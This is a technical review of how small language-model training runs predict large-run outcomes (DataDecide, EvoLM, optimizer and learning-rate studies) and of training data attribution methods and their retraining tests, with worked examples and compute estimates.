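The suite's main measure is decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of corpora that the small and large models rank the same way. Suppose that models trained on four corpora get these test scores:

| Corpus | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 44 |
| B | 32 | 49 |
| C | 33 | 47 |
| D | 35 | 50 |

Four corpora make six pairs. C ranks above B in the small models' results and below B in the large models' results, but the other five pairs have the same order in both, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50% on average. Every pair counts equally, so if the disagreement had been between C and D instead, decision accuracy would still be 83%, but a developer who relied on the small models would have chosen the wrong corpus.

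DataDecide compares 25 training corpora, which form 300 pairs. The better corpus in each pair is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests over three seeds. The ranking at 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. A 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

Some of the 60 or so errors may come from noise in the target ranking. At the largest size, scores on individual tests can have a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. At 2 points, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to separate two similar corpora.

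The choice of test matters as much as the size of the small model. Getting a useful ranking from the easier part of the ARC science test takes about 100,000 times less compute than getting one from some other tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves predicted those runs' final order better than chance.

Small models also give better rankings if the researcher measures the probability they assign to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A weak model may get every programming problem wrong but still give the correct solution a higher probability after training on a better corpus. This measure raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80% on two programming tests but didn't help on two mathematics tests.

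Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it to the largest. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. Extrapolation has the advantage, in principle, of being able to predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. The fitted trends crossed often, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

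### EvoLM

DataDecide varies the data for a single stage of training. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) varied four stages, mainly with models of 1 and 4 billion parameters:

- pretraining on 20 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text;
- continued pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens, mostly mathematics;
- supervised fine-tuning on worked answers to mathematics problems;
- reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers.

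Each model's name describes how it was trained. For example, 1B-160BT-8+42BT-100Kep1-100Kep16 has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of web text, then on 8 billion more mixed with 42 billion tokens of mathematics. It was then fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, seeing each once, and trained with reinforcement learning on 100,000 problems, seeing each 16 times.

EvoLM has more than 100 models, but the listed token budgets imply only about 14 pretraining runs, including some at 0.5 billion parameters. The other models continue from these. Qi and colleagues used up to 32 H100s but do not report total hours. By the 6ND rule, pretraining and continued pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²² operations, slightly more than training the largest Pythia model. That is about 18,000 H100-hours at 38% of peak throughput. Training 100 separate 1-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens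 each would take about 93,000 H100-hours at the same throughput.

The table illustrates the choice between a larger model and more data, showing the percentage of mathematics problems solved after the same 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 4B | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 |
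| 1B | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| 4B | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| 1B | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 |

The smaller model is slightly ahead with 80 billion tokens, but the larger one is far ahead with 160 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens also beats the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion, which took the same pretraining compute. Researchers who tested only one token budget could have reached either conclusion about size, depending on which they chose.

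EvoLM also compared ways to divide 100,000 examples between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Accuracy on mathematics rose as the share given to fine-tuning increased, up to a share of about 70%. Accuracy on other kinds of reasoning was highest when 90% of the examples went to reinforcement learning. The pattern was the same at both model sizes, so in this case testing only the smaller model would have shown which split was best for the larger one.

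The evidence is weaker for replay, which mixes some of the original web text into continued pretraining so that the model forgets less. With no web text among the 50 billion tokens, the model solved 19.3% of grade-school problems. It solved 16.2% with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, 21.0% with 8 billion and 15.2% with 16 billion. Qi and colleagues recommend a replay budget of around 5%, but 8 billion is 5% of the 160 billion tokens used in pretraining and 16% of the tokens in this stage. The scores also fall, rise and fall again as replay increases. With about 1,300 test problems, each score has a standard error of about one point, not counting variation between training runs, so the best mixture may be no better than no replay.

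### What an unfinished run hides

EvoLM also compares the model from a complete 40-billion-token run with a checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run. The two scored almost the same on general tests, 49.4% and 49.1%. After identical fine-tuning, the model from the complete run solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test within 16 attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9.4%.

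Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the checkpoint's higher learning rate. Experiments that fine-tune successive checkpoints, such as those with random rewards on OLMo 2, may therefore underestimate what a model could do after a given amount of data.

DataDecide's intermediate checkpoints ranked corpora as accurately as finished smaller models did at the same compute. This is compatible with EvoLM's result, because all DataDecide models of a given size follow the same learning-rate schedule. Stopping partway through it probably lowers their scores by similar amounts and leaves their order mostly intact. EvoLM compared an unfinished model with a finished one, so stopping early would lower only one of the two scores.

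### A grid of small runs beside Pythia

All Pythia models use Adam, so their checkpoints cannot show whether a pattern depends on the optimizer. Wang, Tang and Qi addressed this in an August 2026 study with 139 small training runs on image classification. The core runs pair each of five architectures with each of six optimizer settings. Other runs vary weight decay, momentum (how strongly past gradients influence each update), the learning-rate schedule or the random seed.

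One of their measures is the share of parameters that keep moving in the same direction from one interval to the next, which would be about 50% if directions were random. In Pythia, biases and other small parameter groups were more predictable than the rest. The same was true in nearly all the image models in the core grid, so the pattern does not come only from Pythia's architecture or from Adam.

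How often parameters kept their direction depended on the optimizer. The researchers compared runs of one architecture at equal training loss, because some optimizers reduce the loss faster than others. Parameters kept their direction most often with SAM, an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss, and about half the time with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. They usually kept it less often with Adam than with plain gradient descent. Optimizers at both ends of this range reached good final accuracy, so predictable movement does not indicate good training.

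The grid's 139 runs probably took less than 100 GPU-hours in total, since a typical run took between 12 and 38 minutes on one A6000, depending on the architecture. Measuring one checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model took about 25 minutes on a 16-core computer without a GPU, or 51 hours for all 123.

The image models pass over their data 50 times, and the Pythia models at most about one and a half times. The researchers measure the image models after each full pass and the Pythia models every 1,000 steps. They therefore compare which parameters are more predictable within each model, rather than comparing levels of predictability between the two groups. The grid is good evidence that the optimizer can change such measurements, but it can't show how Pythia would have developed with Muon.

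### When rankings reverse

Even at one model size, a small change in the learning rate can reverse a comparison between corpora. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus gave better results at the lower of two common learning rates, but the stricter version gave better results at the higher one.

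They explain this with a single gradient step. For a learning rate η, the change in loss on test text is approximately

−aη + bη²

where a measures how well the gradient from the training data matches the direction that would improve the test loss, and b measures the effect of curvature. Suppose one corpus has a = 3 and b = 2, and another has a = 2 and b = 0.5, in arbitrary units. At η = 0.1 the first corpus lowers the loss more, by 0.28 against 0.195. At η = 1 the second does, by 1.5 against 1.

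Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They compared 23 corpora and tuned the large models' settings separately for each corpus. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, partly because they could not test this with DataDecide, which uses the same settings for every corpus at a given size.

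Fixed settings can be a flaw for a developer, who wants the corpus that gives the best model after tuning. A researcher studying how a corpus affects a model's development may prefer them, because tuning would change the learning rate along with the data. Very low learning rates are a poor choice for such research, since a model whose weights barely change may never form the circuits being studied.

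Optimizer comparisons have similar problems. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay. It measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number the alternative needs. Some earlier papers had claimed speedups of 2 or more. But tuning just the learning rate of a commonly used AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast, which is enough to explain many of those claims.

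With careful tuning, the best speedup was 1.4 times at about 100 million parameters and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Extrapolating from a curve fitted to 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, but that model would be about six times larger than any they trained. Muon was best at low ratios of tokens to parameters, but two other optimizers overtook it at eight times the standard ratio. Loss curves sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell, so they advise comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

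The better choice can also reverse over a small range of model sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tests how many times to repeat a limited set of Wikipedia-derived text. Compared with 24 repetitions, 36 gave a lower loss at 35 million parameters but a loss 0.139 nats higher at 80 million. Larger models can memorise more, which may be why heavy repetition hurts them sooner.

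A small-scale comparison is therefore most likely to carry over to larger models when the difference is large compared with the variation between seeds, when both options have suitable settings, and when the effect does not depend on model capacity. The effect of repeating data does depend on capacity. Even DataDecide's 80% figure applies only up to 1 billion parameters and at one ratio of tokens to parameters.

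### Reading a grid that someone else trained

*Signal and Noise* (2025), which also uses decision accuracy, points out that checking small-scale predictions requires training several large models, which is too expensive for most developers. With a public grid of models, one group pays for the training and others can reuse the results. Magnusson (2025) makes Ai2's case for sharing development runs in the DataDecide announcement, and Qi and colleagues also released all of EvoLM's models, data and code.

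Scoring a million tokens with each of DataDecide's 75 finished 1-billion-parameter models would take about eight minutes in total on one H100 at training speed. Even if all 30,000 checkpoints were that large, scoring the same tokens with every checkpoint would take about 52 H100-hours, compared with the 820,000 used to create the suite. A researcher could use the checkpoints to test whether removing code from the data delays a skill, and whether the delay appears with all three seeds.

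The checkpoints, about 29 per model on average, are too sparse for some questions. If the largest models have that many, evenly spaced, the gaps are about 3.4 billion tokens, and the induction circuit could form entirely within one gap. The grid also compares whole corpora, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single training example.

Studying a new corpus still requires new runs, but far fewer than training a new grid would. Three seeds at 1 billion parameters would take about 1,600 H100-hours by the 6ND rule, and possibly several times that in practice. A researcher could then compare the results with those for the 25 corpora already in the suite, provided the new runs use the same code and settings.

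## Data attribution: retraining as the test of an estimate

Data attribution estimates how one output of a model, such as its loss on a particular sentence, would have changed without a few specific training examples, whereas DataDecide compares whole corpora. Alignment researchers could use these estimates to trace harmful behaviour to the text that caused it, so that a developer could remove that text before the next run.

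The only sure way to find out how a set of training examples affected a model is to train again without them. Removing one example directly changes a single update, but every later gradient is then computed from slightly different parameters, so the change spreads through the rest of the run. Replacing a single sequence moved Speck and Shepard's models almost half as far as a new seed would have. Each retraining run also shows the effect of removing only one set of examples, for one seed. Since n examples have 2ⁿ subsets, researchers estimate most effects and retrain only to check the estimates.

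### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated the problem as an ordinary regression. They trained image classifiers on many random subsets of a dataset and recorded how strongly each classifier preferred the correct label for a given test image. They then fitted a linear formula:

predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the subset contained training image i and 0 otherwise, so θᵢ estimates how much that image raises or lowers the output. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that few training images matter for any one test image.

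The formula does not account for what the images show or how they interact, yet its predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the average outputs of networks trained on new random subsets. It also provided a way to choose which images to remove. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the classifier mislabel the test image.

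Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds to train, for a total of about 1,400 A100-hours. They reused the same networks for every test image. Training the smallest model in the original Pythia suite takes 510 A100-hours, so training it 300,000 times would take 153 million A100-hours. A datamodel of Pythia would also need a coefficient for each of 146 million training sequences.

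### The linear datamodeling score

Other methods give each training example a score without any retraining, using gradients or losses. The usual test of these scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues used in *TRAK* (2023). It takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, typically 100, each with half of the examples.
2. Train on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the output over the seeds.
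3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Researchers then average the correlation over many outputs. Suppose a training set has four examples, with scores of 4 for A, 1 for B, −2 for C and 0 for D.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
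|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0.71 |
| A, D | 4 | 0.64 |
| A, C | 2 | 0.52 |
| B, D | 1 | 0.58 |
| B, C | −1 | 0.49 |
| C, D | −2 | 0.40 |

The rankings differ only in the order of the third and fourth subsets, so the LDS is 0.94. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random rankings would average 0. Because only the order counts, a method can have a high LDS and still be wrong about the size of every effect.

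Adding up scores also misses joint effects. Suppose an output requires training on either A or B, which are near-duplicates, and also on either C or D. Of the six possible pairs of examples, four produce the output, while AB and CD do not. But the four examples matter equally, so their scores add up to the same total for every pair. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with the same four-to-two split. In two retraining experiments with groups of training examples, it reports correlations of only 0.34 and 0.03 for additive predictions.

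The settings in the first two steps are common. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) and *LoRIF* (2026) both use 100 half-size subsets, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gives five seeds per subset as an example of standard practice. Together, these settings require 500 runs. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, that would take 255,000 A100-hours, nearly twice as much as training one full set of eight Pythia models. Halving the number of steps to match the halved data would still leave a total of 127,500 A100-hours. The same runs could test any number of attribution methods, but only for that training recipe.

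### Seed noise in the test

Two runs on the same subset give different outputs if their seeds differ, and no score based on the data can predict that difference. Vary and colleagues derive how much this lowers the measured correlation. Let λ be the variance of the output between seeds divided by its variance between subsets. With R seeds per subset,

measured correlation = noise-free correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

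They estimated λ for three tasks from 28,000 training runs in total. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for a perfect attribution method.

| Task | λ | Best score, one seed | Best score, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on QNLI, a question-answering dataset | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

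Only the image classifiers started from random parameters. The other two tasks fine-tuned a fixed pretrained model, so the seed had less effect. Language-model pretraining is probably more like the image classifiers, so a low LDS for pretraining could be due to noise in the test as much as to a poor method.

Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise by estimating its variance from the differences between runs on the same subset, then subtracting its contribution. With two seeds per subset, this reproduced the usual five-seed score using two to five times fewer runs. A second correction removes a bias that comes from having few subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. If both reductions carried over to the smallest Pythia model, 32 subsets with two seeds each would take about 33,000 A100-hours, roughly as much as training the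 6.9-billion-parameter model once.

### Cheaper tests

Most retraining tests on language models therefore use fine-tuning. In the WikiText-2 task, each run trains GPT-2 for fewer than 900 steps on half of 4,656 blocks of text. Researchers can skip this training by reusing other people's runs. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) calculates its LDS from published losses for 100 subsets. *GRASP* (2026) retrains on subsets of pretraining data, but measures the variation between seeds on only 30 subsets, with three seeds each.

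The tail-patch score needs no retraining. The researcher takes the training examples that a method ranks highest for an output, trains the finished model on them for one step, and measures how much more probable the output becomes. *LoRIF* found that this score rose and fell with the LDS for all but one of the methods it compared. However, the score tests only the top-ranked examples, and it measures the effect of seeing them once more at the end of training, which could differ from the effect of never having seen them.

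Another option is to remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain once. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bergson*, an open-source library for data attribution, with a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered text about biological hazards out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model with a low-rank adapter on 130 million tokens, mostly about such hazards, and scored every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that the high-scoring tokens matter as a group, but it does not show whether they are ranked correctly.

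For larger pretrained models, researchers may have to test estimates against something other than retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which covers models with at least 810 million parameters, compares its estimates with the result of further optimisation that starts from the finished model and stays close to it. Agreement shows that the approximation works near the finished model, but not that it predicts the result of retraining without a given training example.

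### What each method needs

Influence functions start from the finished model and treat it as a minimum of the training loss. They estimate how far that minimum would move if one example counted slightly more:

influence of example i on output φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the example's loss changes. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss. Its inverse H⁻¹ converts the gradient into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in flatter directions, and ∇φ converts that movement into a change in the output. For 70 million parameters, H would have 4.9 quadrillion entries. A common approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC needs only one checkpoint, but the formula assumes an exact minimum and an invertible H. Large networks meet neither condition,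 so researchers add a constant, called damping, to the curvature.

Computing the gradient of every training example takes about as much compute as the original run. Searching only a sample of the data reduces the compute in proportion.

Gradient tracing, or TracIn, uses several checkpoints and no curvature. One training step on example i changes the output φ by about −η∇φ·∇ℓᵢ, where η is the learning rate, and TracIn sums this quantity over the checkpoints. TracIn leaves out how later training amplifies or erases the effect of an earlier step.

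TRAK treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters, which reduces attribution to a regression problem with a known solution. It compresses each gradient by random projection, to 2,048 numbers in Vary and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment. At that size, the gradients of all 146 million Pythia sequences would take about 1.2 TB in 32-bit format, compared with about 41,000 TB for the full gradients of the 70-million-parameter model. TRAK also averages its scores over separately trained models. With a single model, its LDS was only 0.096 on CIFAR-2, a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues used up to 100 models. The ten PolyPythias seeds could provide a set of small language models without new training.

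Unrolled differentiation traces an example's effect through the training run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Unlike an influence function, SOURCE can account for the learning-rate schedule and for when the model saw the example.

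Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight of 1 and calculate the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each weight. The calculation starts with the gradient of the output at the final parameters and goes backwards through the run. At each step, the algorithm loads the model's state and the batch, records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, and carries the gradient back to the previous state. It therefore needs the parameters, the optimizer states, the exact data order and a run it can reproduce exactly.

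Storing all 143,000 states of a Pythia run would be impractical, so the algorithm saves some and recomputes the rest. In one strategy from Quirke and colleagues, the number of saved states is proportional to the square root of the number of steps. For Pythia, that would be about 380 states, which would take up about 54 TB for the largest model if each state holds 32-bit parameters and Adam's averages. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC used three to five times as much compute as training for each output, or 15 minutes on one A100. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for one output, but their time hardly rises with more outputs, so MAGIC stops being faster after a few dozen to a hundred outputs.

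Bayesian influence functions use SGLD, the noisy sampler behind LLC estimates, to wander around a checkpoint. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, record the losses on the training and query examples at each sampled point. The influence of example i on example j is

−covariance(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to one example should also lower the loss on the other. The method avoids the Hessian and gives the influence between every pair of individual tokens without extra computation. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it links words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle". But each sampled point requires a forward pass over all the examples, and the results depend on the sampler's settings. Kreer and colleagues report that the LDS is stable over a wide range of settings,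 but this does not address Ji and colleagues' objection that a sampler can move so far that it destroys the model's predictions.

The table shows the estimated compute for scoring all the training data of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The estimates include gradients and forward passes, assumed to run at training speed, but not fitting the curvature. The numbers of checkpoints, models and samples are examples.

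| Method | Material needed | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 1 checkpoint | 510 |
| TracIn | 5 checkpoints | 2,550 |
| SOURCE | 6 checkpoints | 3,060 |
| TRAK | 10 trained models | 5,100 |
| MAGIC | data order and full intermediate states | 1,530 to 2,550 per output |
| Bayesian influence | 1 checkpoint, 100 samples | 17,000 |

### Accuracy in fine-tuning and in pretraining

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods by fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText, with 50 outputs and 400 retraining runs. One of the four, TrackStar, is an influence function that compresses gradients to handle large datasets.

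| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC leads partly because it predicts how one particular model would have changed, while the other methods are usually meant to predict the average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the initial parameters and data order fixed when they retrain, so there is no seed noise. In Vary and colleagues' version of the WikiText-2 task, which averages outputs over five seeds, EK-FAC scores from ten models reached 0.464. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when they remove 1% of the data but less accurate at 20%, because the method assumes that the output changes linearly.

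Results from fine-tuning do not carry over to a full pretraining run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The models had to add and then multiply, but the training data contained these operations only separately or in other orders. As MAGIC worked backwards through the 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter run, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of at least 10⁵² over the whole run. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 10³⁸, so 45% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.22 and 0.17 with two seeds, and with only 12 subsets each, neither differed significantly from chance.

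Estimates were much more accurate over short stretches of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, ranging from before it could do the task to when it solved 174 of 200 problems, and trained each for 100 more steps on new data. Over these steps alone, the median LDS was 0.86 at one checkpoint and 0.99 at the other three. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, the simplest form of gradient tracing, had an LDS of 0.21 and 0.13 on the two stretches where they tried it. In the smaller model, the LDS fell quickly as the stretch got longer, from between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps to 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400.

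These stretches are new branches with their own batch size and learning rate, so the scores do not describe the steps the model originally took. Checking the scores took 48 retraining runs for each stretch, which together processed 42% as many sequences as the original run. The runs for all four stretches processed about 1.7 times as many. Pythia trained for longer, so 48 runs of 100 steps would take only 3.4% of a full run, or about 17 A100-hours for the 70-million-parameter model and 2,400 for the largest.

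### Influence that changes during training

The same example can help a model at one point in training and harm it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues, who retrained a small Pythia model to get closely spaced checkpoints, call the study of these changes stagewise data attribution. They use singular learning theory to predict when influence should peak. Suppose that, during a transition, the probability in the Bayesian account is divided between an old solution, with share p, and a new one, with share 1 − p. The covariance between the losses on two examples then includes the extra term

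p(1 − p) × (change in loss on example i) × (change in loss on example j)

where each change is the difference between the two solutions. The term is largest when p is one half, so influence should peak halfway through the transition, especially between examples on which the solutions differ most.

The researchers tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar curve. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the measured peak in influence.

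In Pythia, the influence between opening and closing brackets and similar marks changed sign early in training. Influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow at about step 128 and declined after about step 30,000. The researchers connect this rise and decline with the induction circuit, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads only from around step 1,000, so the earliest growth may reflect something simpler about repeated words. An experiment in a small language model provides better evidence, because giving repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

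TracIn and SOURCE add up an example's effects over the whole training run, so an example that first helps and later harms can score near zero. That score may be right for deciding whether to remove the example altogether, but it hides the example's effect at any one stage.

### Can anyone detect the effect of one example?

Variation between seeds limits attribution even if the calculation is exact. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all vary when only the order of the data changes. In one test, an example scored high when the model saw it early and much lower when the model saw it later. The paper redefines influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for this randomness. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues predict how the distribution of outputs over runs depends on the data. An example can matter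 without changing the average, for instance by making the outcome vary more from seed to seed.

The number of runs needed to detect a change in the average follows from a standard calculation. If an output has a standard deviation of σ between seeds and removing an example shifts its average by δ, an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level requires about

16 × (σ/δ)²

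runs with the example and as many without it. A shift as large as σ takes 32 runs in total. A shift of one tenth of σ takes 3,200, or 1.6 million A100-hours for the smallest model in the original Pythia suite.

Most single examples probably have much smaller effects. Suppose all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images affected an output equally strongly, some raising it and some lowering it. With the λ of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured, each effect would be about 1/200 of σ, and detecting one would take more than 600,000 runs with the image and as many without it. Real effects are unequal, and each run on a random half of the data provides information about every image. These two facts help explain how 300,000 runs were enough to find the few hundred images that matter most for a prediction.

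MAGIC fixes the random seed, which removes the noise from varying it but limits the result to one training run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text with a different seed, optimizer or batch size, the rankings correlated at no more than 0.09. Averaging over seeds would in principle give the typical effect of each block. But if the rankings from any two seeds correlate at 0.05, an average would need about 80 seeds to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the average over all possible seeds.

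Groups of examples gave more consistent results. The arithmetic data came in four formats, and the same formats dominated the top and bottom of the ranking in different runs. Worked examples made up 2.6 times their expected share of the most helpful 5% of blocks when the skill first appeared, but also 2.4 times their share of the most harmful 5%, so their scores do not show whether the format helps overall. The researchers therefore removed one format at a time and continued training from the same checkpoint, with three seeds. Models that continued without worked examples solved none of the 200 test problems, while those that continued without an equal number of random blocks solved an average of 148. The test uses the same layout as the worked examples, so the models may have needed them to learn the layout as well as the arithmetic.
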